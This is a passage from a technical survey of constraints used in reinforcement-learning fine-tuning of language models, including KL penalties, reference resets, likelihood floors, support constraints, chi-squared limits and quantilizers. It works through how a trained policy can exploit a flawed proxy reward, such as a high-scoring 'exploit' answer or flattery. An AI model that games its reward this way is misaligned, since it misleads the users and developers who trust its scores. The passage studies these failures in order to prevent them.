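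Lee and colleagues give each prompt its own trust region. For each prompt, their method maximises the average reward while keeping the KL from the old policy below δ. The solution has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty, with the old policy as the reference and a coefficient λ that differs between prompts. In the running example, δ = 0.04 gives a λ of about 4. If another prompt had the same probabilities but scores one tenth as large, its λ would be about 0.4 and the policy would move just as far on it. With a shared coefficient of 4, the policy would hardly change on that prompt. Lee and colleagues argue that a uniform limit lets the model become almost deterministic on easy prompts while leaving it too little room to explore on hard ones.

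QUATRO's loss also avoids the problem with clipped ratios. It subtracts the log-ratio ln(π/μ) from each answer's advantage, so the update lowers an answer's probability if it has risen too far. In tests on mathematical reasoning with Qwen2.5-Math models, training stayed stable at higher learning rates and with older samples. The gains over GRPO-style methods were larger when the model had more attempts at each problem. But the program estimates λ from the sampled answers, so an exploit missing from the sample doesn't affect the step size.

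### What happens without a pull toward the rollout policy

Some methods add a KL penalty toward the *rollout policy*, the policy that generated the current batch. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) tested how much this penalty contributes when rewards are sparse. He trained small two-layer transformers from scratch to reverse a sequence of binary tokens, and rewarded them only if the whole output was correct. GRPO sampled eight answers to each prompt and reused each batch for several gradient steps.

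| Sequence length | Error of GRPO with the KL penalty | Error of GRPO without it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5% | 66.6% |
| 8 | 27.6% | 92.5% |
| 9 | 30.0% | over 95% |
| 10 | 50.4% | over 95% |

Both versions used PPO's clipping, so clipping alone was not enough to keep training stable. A related test suggests that the KL penalty helps even on prompts where every answer gets the same score. Early in training with 32 answers per prompt, all the answers were wrong on about 90% of prompts. These groups give no information about which answer is better, but once other prompts have moved the shared parameters, the KL penalty on these groups pulls the policy back toward the rollout policy. When Kaddour removed groups with identical scores from the loss, the final error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

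Kaddour's own method, TPO, includes the rollout policy in the training target. It multiplies the old probability of each sampled answer by the exponential of its standardised score, rescales the results and trains the policy to match them. The error was 7.4% at length 10, but exceeded 99% when he left the old probabilities out of the target. These toy models have an exact reward, so the results concern stability, not reward hacking. Kaddour also compared TPO with GRPO on language models of about 1.5 billion parameters, but did not repeat the KL ablation there.

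### How small steps add up

*Reference resets* replace the reference policy with the current policy at intervals during training. A KL penalty used with resets does not limit the policy's total change, and neither do limits on single updates. Liu and colleagues proposed resets in 2025 for long training runs on reasoning problems, because the KL penalty eventually outweighed the reward and progress stalled.

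With exact optimisation, we can calculate what resets do. The first round moves the policy to q(y) exp(r(y)/β), rescaled to sum to 1. The second round starts from that policy and multiplies by the same exponential again, which gives q(y) exp(2r(y)/β). After i rounds, the policy is the one that a single round would have reached with a penalty of β/i, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the running example at β = 4:

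| Round | Equivalent β | Probability of the exploit | True reward | KL from the previous reference | KL from the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.008 | 1.73 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.056 | 1.40 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 0.295 | −1.32 | 0.30 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.736 | −6.69 | 0.42 | 4.62 |

The second round takes the true reward below the original 1.59, and the fourth reaches the ruinous β = 1 policy. A developer who watched only the KL in the penalty would never see more than 0.42 nats. The KLs of the four rounds add up to 0.86 nats, but the policy ends up 4.62 nats from where it started, because KL divergences don't add like distances along a line.

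Keeping a fixed anchor alongside the limit on each update prevents this. Lee and colleagues show that if each update also has a KL penalty of weight b toward the pretrained model, the update's target is a weighted geometric average of the trust-region solution and that model. If λ stays constant, repeated updates make the policy converge to the one that a single penalty of strength λb would produce. With λ = 4, b = 1 and the original reference as the pretrained model, the true reward in the running example settles at 1.73.

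### Why resets sometimes help anyway

The β/i result describes fully optimised policies, which real training rarely produces. Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. A large "gold" reward model supplied the preference labels and served as the true reward, while smaller reward models trained on those labels served as the proxy. The researchers compared GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty against GRPO with a penalty whose reference they reset, usually every 200 gradient steps. They also tested DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and TR-DPO, which adds resets to DPO. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's summary higher than the one in the dataset.

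| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets | DPO | TR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

Resets improved three of the four GRPO models by 8 to 16 percentage points but did not improve Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For Pythia 1B, the researchers compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06. After about 1,200 steps, when the β/i formula predicts that the two runs will match, their proxy rewards were roughly similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

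Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the optimum that training finds. The gradient grows at the start of each round and shrinks only after the reward has levelled off. As it shrinks, the policy settles into a flatter region, where small changes in the parameters barely affect the reward. The proxy reward model also agreed better with the gold model on the policy's answers in these regions, so the next round starts where the proxy is more reliable. The same reasoning led them to penalise large gradients directly, a method known as gradient regularisation.

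They also checked whether resets help only by weakening the penalty. No fixed β matched the resets. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference did better than a constant β but worse than the resets. Moving the reference therefore seems to help in itself, perhaps because it keeps the policy near a good region found in an earlier round.

However, the comparison with the formula is a little inexact. The experiment included the penalty in the loss and estimated it with the default method of a common training library. If that default is K3, as in most GRPO software, the penalty's gradient is that of the forward KL, while the β/i result assumes reverse KL. The gold model is itself a reward model, so this experiment can't detect flaws that the gold model shares with the proxy.

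Results were less encouraging in a second set of experiments, which used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. Resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for the ordinary penalty in a 0.5B model, but 27.1% against 27.6% at 1.5B and 49.2% against 52.8% at 3B. In three runs of the whole 1.5B pipeline, resets won only once, with the most accurate reward model. That fits the calculation above, since each reset lets the policy follow the proxy further, which helps most when the proxy is good. Developers who use resets need an independent check on quality between rounds, because the KL penalty no longer limits the total change.

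### Other references that move

Gorbatovski and colleagues published TR-DPO at a 2025 conference. DPO's loss compares the policy's probabilities with a reference policy's, and TR-DPO replaces that reference with the current policy after a set number of updates. The aim was to stop preferred answers from losing probability during training. In the TL;DR tests, the Pythia models did up to 1.4 percentage points worse with this change, and the Qwen models did up to 1.8 points better. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resetting the reference helps less with DPO because there is no reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit.

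Elastic Reset, a 2023 method by Noukhovitch and colleagues, keeps a running average of the policy's weights. It periodically replaces the policy with that average and restarts the average from the initial model. Each reset therefore moves the policy back toward its earlier weights, whereas resetting the reference lets the policy continue from its current weights.

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with corrections. After the policy writes an answer, the original model is prompted to repeat it word for word if it is good and otherwise to fix it with as few edits as possible. An added loss then trains the policy to produce the edited version, but only if the reward function scores it higher than the policy's own answer. Because the target stays close to what the policy currently writes, the policy can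 move far from its starting point and still be corrected when its output degenerates.

In experiments with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on dialogue and programming, the reward and the KL from the starting model both kept rising under this method. With a fixed KL penalty, both levelled off, and with no constraint the reward eventually collapsed. In a separate programming test, Ma and colleagues trained a 1.5B Qwen coding model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The refiner raised its average score on four benchmarks from 29.3% to 33.0%, but training took 48% longer. The comparison with the fixed penalty may overstate the refiner's advantage, because the researchers deliberately chose a learning rate at which training under that penalty was starting to collapse.

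The refiner can repair broken text or faulty code, but it does little to protect against a bad reward. If the policy writes the exploit and the refiner turns it into the careful answer, the proxy reward drops from 10 to 3, and the program discards the correction. In the programming tasks, the reward came from running the code, which makes such errors less likely. The dialogue experiment used a learned reward model and reported only that model's scores, so it can't show whether the answers improved.

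## Requiring outputs to be likely under the reference policy

A KL penalty compares how often the trained policy and the reference policy give each answer. A likelihood constraint uses only the reference policy's probability, and it has two main forms:

- A *likelihood floor* forbids every answer whose reference probability q(y) is below a set value.
- An *average likelihood penalty* subtracts λ times the average negative log-likelihood of the trained policy's answers, measured under the reference policy.

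With the penalty, training maximises

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) + λ Σ p(y) ln q(y)

Like the floor, this objective puts no value on variety.

### The running example under both forms

A floor of 0.01 rules out the exploit, so the best policy always gives the careful answer and earns a true reward of 3. With a KL penalty of any strength, the true reward on this prompt is at most about 1.74. Any floor above 0.001 and up to 0.299 gives the same result as the 0.01 floor. A higher floor leaves only the plain answer, and a lower one allows the exploit, which earns a true reward of −10.

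With the average penalty, each answer's adjusted score is its proxy reward minus λ times its negative log-likelihood. The scores are 1 − 0.36λ for the plain answer, 3 − 1.21λ for the careful one and 10 − 6.91λ for the exploit. The objective is the average of the adjusted scores, so the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer. That is the exploit when λ is below 1.23, the careful answer when λ is between 1.23 and 2.35, and the plain answer above that.

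| Penalty strength (β or λ) | True reward with a KL penalty | Best policy with an average likelihood penalty | Its true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.69 | Always the exploit | −10 |
| 2 | 1.40 | Always careful | 3 |
| 4 | 1.73 | Always plain | 1 |

The average penalty does much better than KL at a strength of 2 and worse at the other two strengths. At a strength of 4, the policy scores below the reference policy's 1.59 because the penalty favors the most typical answer even when that answer is mediocre. The optimum under the average penalty can also change abruptly. Lowering λ from 1.24 to 1.22 takes the true reward from 3 to −10, whereas the KL optimum would shift only slightly.

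A developer could instead cap the average negative log-likelihood. A cap of 4.61 nats corresponds to a probability of 0.01, but it is much weaker than a probability floor of 0.01. The careful answer has a negative log-likelihood of only 1.21 nats, so the policy can give the exploit 60% of the time and still meet the cap. The true reward is then −4.75.

### What the missing entropy term changes

Reverse KL is the average negative log-likelihood under the reference policy minus the trained policy's entropy, so a KL penalty is an average likelihood penalty plus a reward for entropy. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) writes the objective this way, adding each token's log-probability under the original model and subtracting its log-probability under the trained one. Removing the subtracted term leaves only the likelihood penalty.

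We can also give the two parts different weights, λ for the negative log-likelihood and α for the entropy. The best policy is then proportional to

q(y)^(λ/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Setting α equal to λ gives the ordinary KL optimum, and as α approaches zero the policy settles on one answer. In the running example at λ = 2, lowering α from 2 to 1 cuts the exploit's probability from 5.6% to 0.7% and raises the true reward from 1.40 to 2.06, because the reward for variety was making the exploit more likely. At λ = 1, however, the exploit has the highest adjusted score, so lowering α from 1 to 0.5 raises its probability from 74% to 92%.

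Researchers have both lowered and raised the entropy weight. *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) lowers it, on the grounds that a policy fitted by reverse KL may spread into regions where the reference policy has little probability. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) raises it to preserve variety, and reports the best results at an intermediate weight, since quality starts to fall at higher ones. Both papers keep the entropy term, which a pure likelihood penalty removes.

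### When the harmful answer is common

The floor worked in the earlier example because the harmful answer was rare. Flattery may not be rare, because a model that imitates people can learn to flatter as often as they do. Suppose the reference policy gives the plain answer 50% of the time, the careful answer 20% and a flattering answer 30%. The flattering answer has a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of −1, and the other rewards are unchanged. The reference policy's average true reward is then 0.80.

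A floor of 0.01 now permits all three answers, so the best policy always flatters and the true reward falls to −1. A floor above 0.30 would exclude the flattery, but also the careful answer. The average penalty also fails to select the careful answer at any value of λ, because flattery scores higher and is more probable. The policy always flatters until λ reaches about 7.8, and above that it always gives the plain answer.

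A KL penalty also fails here, though less badly. At β = 4, half of the policy's answers are flattering and it earns 0.41, because the entropy reward keeps some probability on the other answers. A likelihood constraint can stop training from making a rare fault common, but it does not protect against a fault that is already common in the reference policy.

### Support constraints in offline reinforcement learning

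Researchers developed likelihood floors mainly in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards. The record might come from human drivers or a scripted robot, and the policy that produced it is called the *behaviour policy*. Its *support* is the set of actions it takes with probability above zero or, in practice, above a small threshold. A *support constraint* keeps the trained policy's actions inside that set.

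The constraint is meant to prevent an error much like the exploit. A network called a Q-function estimates the total future reward of each action in each state, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. For actions missing from the record, these estimates are guesses. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that ordinary reinforcement learning corrects such errors because the policy tries overrated actions and gets poor rewards, whereas in offline training it never tries them. Offline training also uses the Q-function's own estimates as targets in later training, so an error in one state spreads to others.

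*Data-driven deep reinforcement learning* (Kumar, 2020) shows this in a simulated running task. A standard algorithm trained on recordings of an expert failed in every run, and ten times as much data did not solve the problem. Training a language model against a fixed reward model is similar in one respect, because an overrated answer keeps its high score no matter how often the policy gives it.

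A penalty on divergence from the behaviour policy would reduce these errors, but Levine and colleagues argue for restricting the trained policy to actions the behaviour policy might take (a support constraint). If the behaviour policy chose actions uniformly at random, the data would cover every action and show which ones worked. A KL constraint would still force the trained policy to act partly at random, while a support constraint would let it take the best action every time.

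Their other example, for which Kumar gives numbers, is a line world, a row of squares on which the agent has to reach a goal to the right of its starting square. On the squares in between, the behaviour policy moves left 90% of the time. Moving right is unusual but well within the support, so a support constraint permits the policy that always moves right and always reaches the goal. If we allow a KL of 0.1 nats on each square, the policy can move right at most 26% of the time. Kumar shows that under this kind of constraint, the chance of reaching the goal tends to zero as the row gets longer.

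Weakening the penalty does not solve the problem either. The policy needs a strong penalty to the left of the start, because the record contains no moves to the right there and the Q-function's estimates for them are unreliable. It needs a weak penalty between the start and the goal. A single coefficient can't meet both needs, but a floor can because it depends on what the record contains at each square.

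Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, found the same conflict in a maze. The recorded behaviour was consistent and safe in the narrow corridors, where departing from it meant hitting a wall, but varied and mostly unhelpful in the wide rooms. Two standard methods copied the poor behaviour in the rooms too closely to reach the goal, and hit the corridor walls when their constraints were weakened. The researchers' own method, which approximates a support constraint, succeeded 80% of the time. They also tested it on Atari games and simulated robot manipulation, but not on language.

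### From a floor in every state to an average penalty

*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) presented an early support method that enforced the constraint indirectly. It limited a distance between small samples of actions from the two policies. In practice, this distance was more sensitive to differences in support than to differences in probability. Wu, Wu and colleagues later found in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the earlier method performed poorly and enforced the constraint only loosely. Their method, SPOT, estimates the behaviour policy's probabilities directly.

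SPOT trains a policy that gives a single action π(s) in each state s. Wu and colleagues start from a floor ε on the behaviour policy's probability π_β:

ln π_β(π(s) | s) > ln ε in every state s

Requiring outputs to be likely under the reference policy takes a separate constraint for every state, and there may be infinitely many states, so the average over the recorded states is constrained instead. That constraint is then turned into a penalty of λ times the average negative log-likelihood.

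Wu and colleagues call it a heuristic approximation to constrain the average over states instead of every state. The average constraint no longer guarantees a minimum probability in each state. Suppose there are 100 states and ε is 0.01. If the policy takes actions with a probability of 0.5 under the reference policy in 90 of them, it can take actions with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ in the other ten. The penalty still discourages improbable actions, but a large enough error in the Q-function can outweigh it, as the exploit's score did at low λ.

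SPOT was tested on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data from simulated control tasks. The scores below are totals over nine datasets of walking and running robots and six of a robot finding its way through a maze. Two strong alternatives are CQL, which lowers the value estimates for unfamiliar actions, and IQL, which avoids evaluating them at all.

| Tasks | CQL | IQL | SPOT |
|---|---|---|---|
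| Walking and running | 698.5 | 692.4 | 773.0 |
| Mazes | 218.0 | 392.4 | 359.6 |

SPOT was clearly ahead on walking and running and slightly behind IQL in the mazes. In a separate comparison, after further training in the maze environment, SPOT's score rose from 367.8 to 569.0 and IQL's from 378.6 to 490.4. However, the researchers chose λ by testing a few values in the live environment, which a developer working only from recordings can't do.

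SPOT's policy is deterministic, so the lack of an entropy reward matters little. When Wu and colleagues tried a stochastic policy without an entropy reward, it quickly became almost deterministic, as expected from the calculation for the average penalty. This is harmless for a robot that needs one good movement, but a language model usually needs to give varied answers.

### Penalties that apply only outside the support

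SPOT's penalty also affects actions well inside the support, because it always favours more probable actions. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows this effect in a small grid where the agent can move only right or down. The behaviour policy becomes less likely to take the correct action as the agent nears the goal. A KL-based method learned a policy with the same decline. SPOT did well while the correct action was fairly probable, then switched to the more probable wrong one.

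Their method subtracts a fixed penalty λ from the score of any action below the floor. This is the same as penalising the total probability that the policy places outside the support, a measure Levine and colleagues had suggested in 2020. In the running example with a floor of 0.01, the exploit's adjusted score is 10 − λ, so the policy chooses the careful answer only if λ is above 7. If a larger scoring error raised the exploit's score to 20, λ would have to exceed 17. The penalty works like a true floor only when it is larger than any advantage the scorer might wrongly give to a forbidden answer.

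On D4RL, the method scored higher than SPOT on several datasets, including 100.9 against 86.0 on one set of recordings of a hopping robot. But the two methods differ in more than the penalty, because Gao and colleagues also replaced SPOT's density estimator with a more accurate diffusion model. They needed the accuracy because their penalty jumps at the floor, where a small error in the estimated probability can impose or remove the whole penalty, whereas the same error changes SPOT's penalty only slightly.

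Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow any action within a set distance of a recorded one, which avoids estimating probabilities. The distance is smaller around good actions and larger around poor ones. With enough data, the permitted region approximates the support. They report state-of-the-art results on D4RL. The method needs a measure of distance between actions, such as the difference between two motor commands. Written answers have no obvious equivalent, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

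Mao and colleagues also prove that a limit on divergence caps how far a policy can improve on the behaviour policy, but the cap is very loose. If each reward is at most 1, γ is 0.99 and the KL is at most 0.02, the cap is 2,000, although the total reward can never exceed 100. The line world and the grid are therefore better evidence that the restriction matters.

Results on real benchmarks are less clear. According to Singh and colleagues, methods that limit divergence had done better on D4RL than support methods, which they attribute to recordings that vary by similar amounts in every state. SPOT's results on walking and running favor support methods instead, so the ranking seems to depend on the implementation as well as the type of constraint. The question was still open in October 2026, when *LASER* (2026) argued that divergence penalties can either allow unfamiliar actions or limit improvement.

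A threshold of zero can be too low to exclude an exploit. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a 2023 method that permits every action with a probability above zero and weights the permitted actions only by exp(A/α), where A is the advantage. The behaviour policy's relative probabilities for those actions then have no effect. In the running example at α = 1, this rule produces the exploit 99.9% of the time. With a floor of 0.01 added, it produces the careful answer 88% of the time and the plain answer 12%, for a true reward of 2.76. A floor can therefore be combined with an entropy reward to keep some variety, provided the floor is high enough to exclude the exploit.

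### A support constraint for language models

The results for SPOT, the support-only penalty and the neighbourhood method come entirely from simulated control and small grids. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, applied the idea to language. They measure support against the data used to train the reward model, because its scores should be reliable there. Their reward model keeps its original language-model output alongside the new scoring output, and they train it to predict both people's choices and the next token in the preference data.

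During reinforcement learning, a second network estimates the future reward from each partial answer. If the policy generates a token outside the support, the method trains that network toward the lowest possible value for that token. Tokens inside the support keep their usual values, so the constraint does not favour the more common ones.

Dai and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward and trained smaller reward models, with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, on its labels. The smaller models matched the large one on 75.9% of comparisons when every token in an answer was inside the support, but on only 58.1%, not far above chance, when an answer contained unsupported tokens. Unsupported tokens became much more frequent as ordinary training over-optimised the reward.

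With the support constraint, the true reward kept rising for all three sizes of reward model, while most of the five alternatives eventually lowered it. The method also stayed reliable at KL distances where a KL penalty had failed. This supports the argument from the line world, because the policy could move far from the reference without producing answers that the reward model scored wrongly.

The experiment used another model's judgement as the true reward, and Dai and colleagues note that human preferences are less consistent. They also assume that the reward model is sound on the kind of data it trained on. If the people who labelled that data preferred flattery, flattering answers would be inside the support and keep their high scores.

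### Length, repetition and language drift

The running example treats an answer as one choice, but a real answer becomes less probable with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a floor of 0.01 on the whole answer rules out anything longer than six tokens. The average penalty also favours short answers. At the same token probability, a 20-token answer has a negative log-likelihood of 14 nats and a 200-token answer has 139, so at λ = 0.1 the longer one needs 12.5 more points of reward to match the shorter one's score. KL doesn't inherently favour short answers, because it subtracts the policy's entropy, which also grows with length. An unchanged policy therefore has a KL of zero however long its answers are.

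Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens removes the preference for short answers but can hide an unlikely token. For example, an answer with one token of probability 0.0001 and 199 of probability 0.9 has an average negative log-probability of only 0.15 nats per token, compared with 0.69 for text whose tokens all have a probability of 0.5. A minimum probability for each token would catch the unlikely one, but it would also block the rare tokens that Qi and colleagues consider useful for starting new lines of reasoning, and it could still let through a false claim made in ordinary words.

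A model can also write probable text without writing well by repeating itself. After a phrase has appeared several times, a language model may give the next repetition a very high probability. A hundred tokens at probability 0.99 add about 1 nat of negative log-likelihood, less than two tokens at 0.5. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) warns that training toward human preferences can reduce variety or increase repetition. None of the methods tested there caused severe repetition, but none of them rewarded a model for the likelihood of its own text under a reference. The risk from a likelihood penalty has therefore been calculated but not yet measured.

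Dialogue agents that learn by completing tasks provide more direct evidence. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe how such agents gradually lose the grammar and meaning of the language they started with, because the reward depends only on the task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied this drift in a translation game where agents were rewarded only for successful communication. Adding the log-likelihood of each message under a language model to the reward reduced the drift somewhat but did not preserve meaning. The agents also overused common grammatical words, which made their word choice much narrower than in natural language. Word frequencies stayed closest to the original when messages were also required to match images.

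A language model that scores only the text can miss a change of meaning if the new wording is just as common. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), an agent describing pictures sometimes used "tree" to mean the ground. The researchers measured this kind of drift with a model that also received the picture, so that a fluent description of the wrong thing would get a low probability. They used the score only to detect drift, but a likelihood constraint likewise can help preserve meaning only if the reference model's input includes the information needed to check it.

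## What different divergence limits guarantee

A likelihood floor bans answers that the reference policy rarely gives. A limit on divergence lets the fine-tuned policy give them more often than the reference policy does, up to a maximum that depends on the divergence used.

### How common a rare event can become

For any event, such as the policy giving the exploit, let q be its probability under the reference policy and p its probability under the trained policy. If we group all possible answers by whether they count as the event, the divergence between the policies over these two groups is never larger than their divergence over all answers. A limit on the full divergence therefore also limits the two-group divergence, and we can solve the resulting inequality for p.

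The table below includes *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average of the ratio p(y)/q(y) over the trained policy's answers, minus 1. It also includes a ratio cap, which limits p(y)/q(y) for every answer.

| Limit | What p must satisfy | Highest p if q = 0.001 | Highest p if q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation of 0.1 | p ≤ q + 0.1 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| KL of 1 nat | p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ 1 | 22% | 9.5% |
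| Chi-squared of 1 | p ≤ q + √(q(1 − q)) | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Ratio cap of 10 | p ≤ 10q | 1% | 0.001% |

A policy can reach each of these values by multiplying the probability of every answer in the event by the same factor. For KL, the condition implies that p is at most (1 + ln 2)/ln(1/q). This bound shrinks inversely with the logarithm of 1/q, so making an event a thousand times rarer only roughly halves the probability the limit allows.

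These limits are in different units, so the table does not show that a ratio cap is stricter than a KL budget. The limits differ in how fast the probability they allow shrinks as an event gets rarer. A KL budget of 0.082 nats, a chi-squared budget of 1 and a ratio cap of 33 all allow an event with probability 0.001 to reach about 3.3%. For an event with probability 0.000001, the KL budget allows 1%, the chi-squared budget 0.1% and the ratio cap 0.003%.

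The choice of divergence can also change which of two policies is closer to the reference. The table compares two policies from the running example, one that nearly always gives the careful answer and one that gives the exploit one time in ten.

| Policy | True reward | Total variation | KL | Chi-squared | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always careful | 2.97 | 0.69 | 1.14 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
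| Some exploit | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 10.0 | 101 |

The bad policy is closer to the reference than the good one by total variation and KL, but farther from it by chi-squared and the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. KL averages the logarithm of this ratio, so an exploit that has become 101 times as common counts as 4.6. Chi-squared averages the ratio minus one, so the same exploit counts as 100.

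### Ratio caps and quantilizers

Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a policy that satisfies a ratio cap. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible answers by score, keeps the highest-scoring answers that together make up a fraction f of the reference probability, and picks one at random in proportion to their reference probabilities. No answer can then be more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

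With f = 0.1, the top tenth of the reference policy's answers in the running example consists of the exploit (0.1% of all answers) and careful answers (9.9%). The quantilizer therefore gives the exploit 1% of the time and the careful answer 99% of the time, for a true reward of 2.87. Any cap between 1 and about 108 improves on the reference. The best cap, about 3.3, gives a true reward of 2.96, while a KL penalty gives at most 1.74.

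The cap also limits average harm, whatever errors the scorer makes. If harm is never negative and every answer is at most ten times as common as before, the average harm is at most ten times what it was. The same bound holds when a developer samples ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because an answer can only be kept if it was among the ten.

A cap of 10 allows up to ten times the harm, which is acceptable only if the reference policy causes very little. In the earlier variant of the example, where the reference flatters 30% of the time, this cap lets the policy flatter every time. A cap on whole answers also leaves training little room to change the probability of individual tokens. If the change is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, a cap of 10 lets each token become only 0.23% more probable.

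### Why total variation is a poor limit

Cohen and colleagues' main result concerns reference policies that imitate people imperfectly, but they also proved a theorem on why total variation is a poor limit. Total variation measures how much probability moves, but not where it goes. In the running example, the policy that raises the average score most within a given limit takes probability from the lowest-scoring answer and gives all of it to the highest-scoring one.

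In the example, that means moving probability directly from the plain answer to the exploit. With a budget of D, up to 0.70, the true reward is 1.59 − 11D, so every budget above zero makes the policy worse than the reference. A penalty doesn't help either. If it is more than 9 points per unit of total variation, the policy stays at the reference. Between 7 and 9 points, the policy replaces every plain answer with the exploit, and below 7 it always gives the exploit.

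When rewards are bounded, a total variation limit bounds how far the average reward can fall. True rewards in the example run from −10 to 3, so a budget of 0.1 can lower the average by at most 1.3. This is why total variation is useful in the trust-region bounds for single updates, which need to control the size of an error. But a total variation limit allows the same shift in probability toward a rare exploit as toward a well-supported improvement.

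### When scoring errors have no upper limit

The exploit's score has been fixed at 10 so far. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider scorers whose errors can be arbitrarily large, though larger errors are rarer. They write the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error. The outcome under a KL limit then depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error grows.

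A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding a value t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−at) with a > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. If the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily close to zero.

To prove this, Kwa and colleagues pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of scores above t to c/t, for some constant c. Answers with these scores then contribute at least about c points to the average. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/F), where F is the reference model's probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/F) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises.

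The calculation for c = 10 compares a heavy-tailed score distribution, where the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, with a light-tailed one, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In both cases the average score rises by at least about 10 points. With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve that gain with almost no KL divergence by making very rare, enormous scores slightly more common, but with the light tail it still needs about 10 nats.

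The same construction works for a language model, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text and the score depends only on the finished text. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average under the policy approaches its average under the reference policy as the KL divergence between them tends to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the improvement in true utility shrinks to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

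The problem also appears in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, q(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. With heavy-tailed scores, Z is infinite for every β, so no best policy exists. The proof shows only that these bad policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that what training finds depends on its dynamics. Bounding the reward removes the problem but can create another. For example, an automated trader with a clipped reward has no incentive to seek further gains or avoid further losses once it reaches the clipping limits.

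If the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty toward zero raises the average true utility without limit. This happens because high scores come partly from high utility.

Independence is essential here. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that errs only on answers of middling quality and is right on average at every level of quality. If its errors vary more than quality does, very high scores come almost entirely from middling answers that it overrated. Selecting for higher scores then stops improving quality. Error also depends on quality in the running example, where the largest error falls on the worst answer.

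Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of two open reward models, a Pythia 1.4B-based model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences whose Starling scores were too high. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.03 points.

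Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think errors and quality are probably dependent in practice. Even if reward models are light-tailed, this dependence would explain why Gao, Schulman and Hilton earlier saw quality fall under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot account for the success of training from human feedback.

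### What chi-squared adds

A limit on chi-squared divergence prevents the easy gains in the heavy-tailed example. The two shifts in the table have chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and, at the higher threshold, 100 million. In general, the average score can rise by at most the square root of the product of the chi-squared divergence and the variance of the reference policy's scores. This bound requires a finite variance. If the probability of exceeding t were 1/t^1.5, the variance would be infinite, and the same kind of shift could produce large gains under a chi-squared limit too. A ratio cap limits the gain as long as the reference policy's average score is finite.

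The best policy under a chi-squared penalty also reacts less to extreme scores. If we subtract λ times the chi-squared divergence from the reward, the best policy is

p(y) = q(y) × max(0, (r(y) − c)/(2λ))

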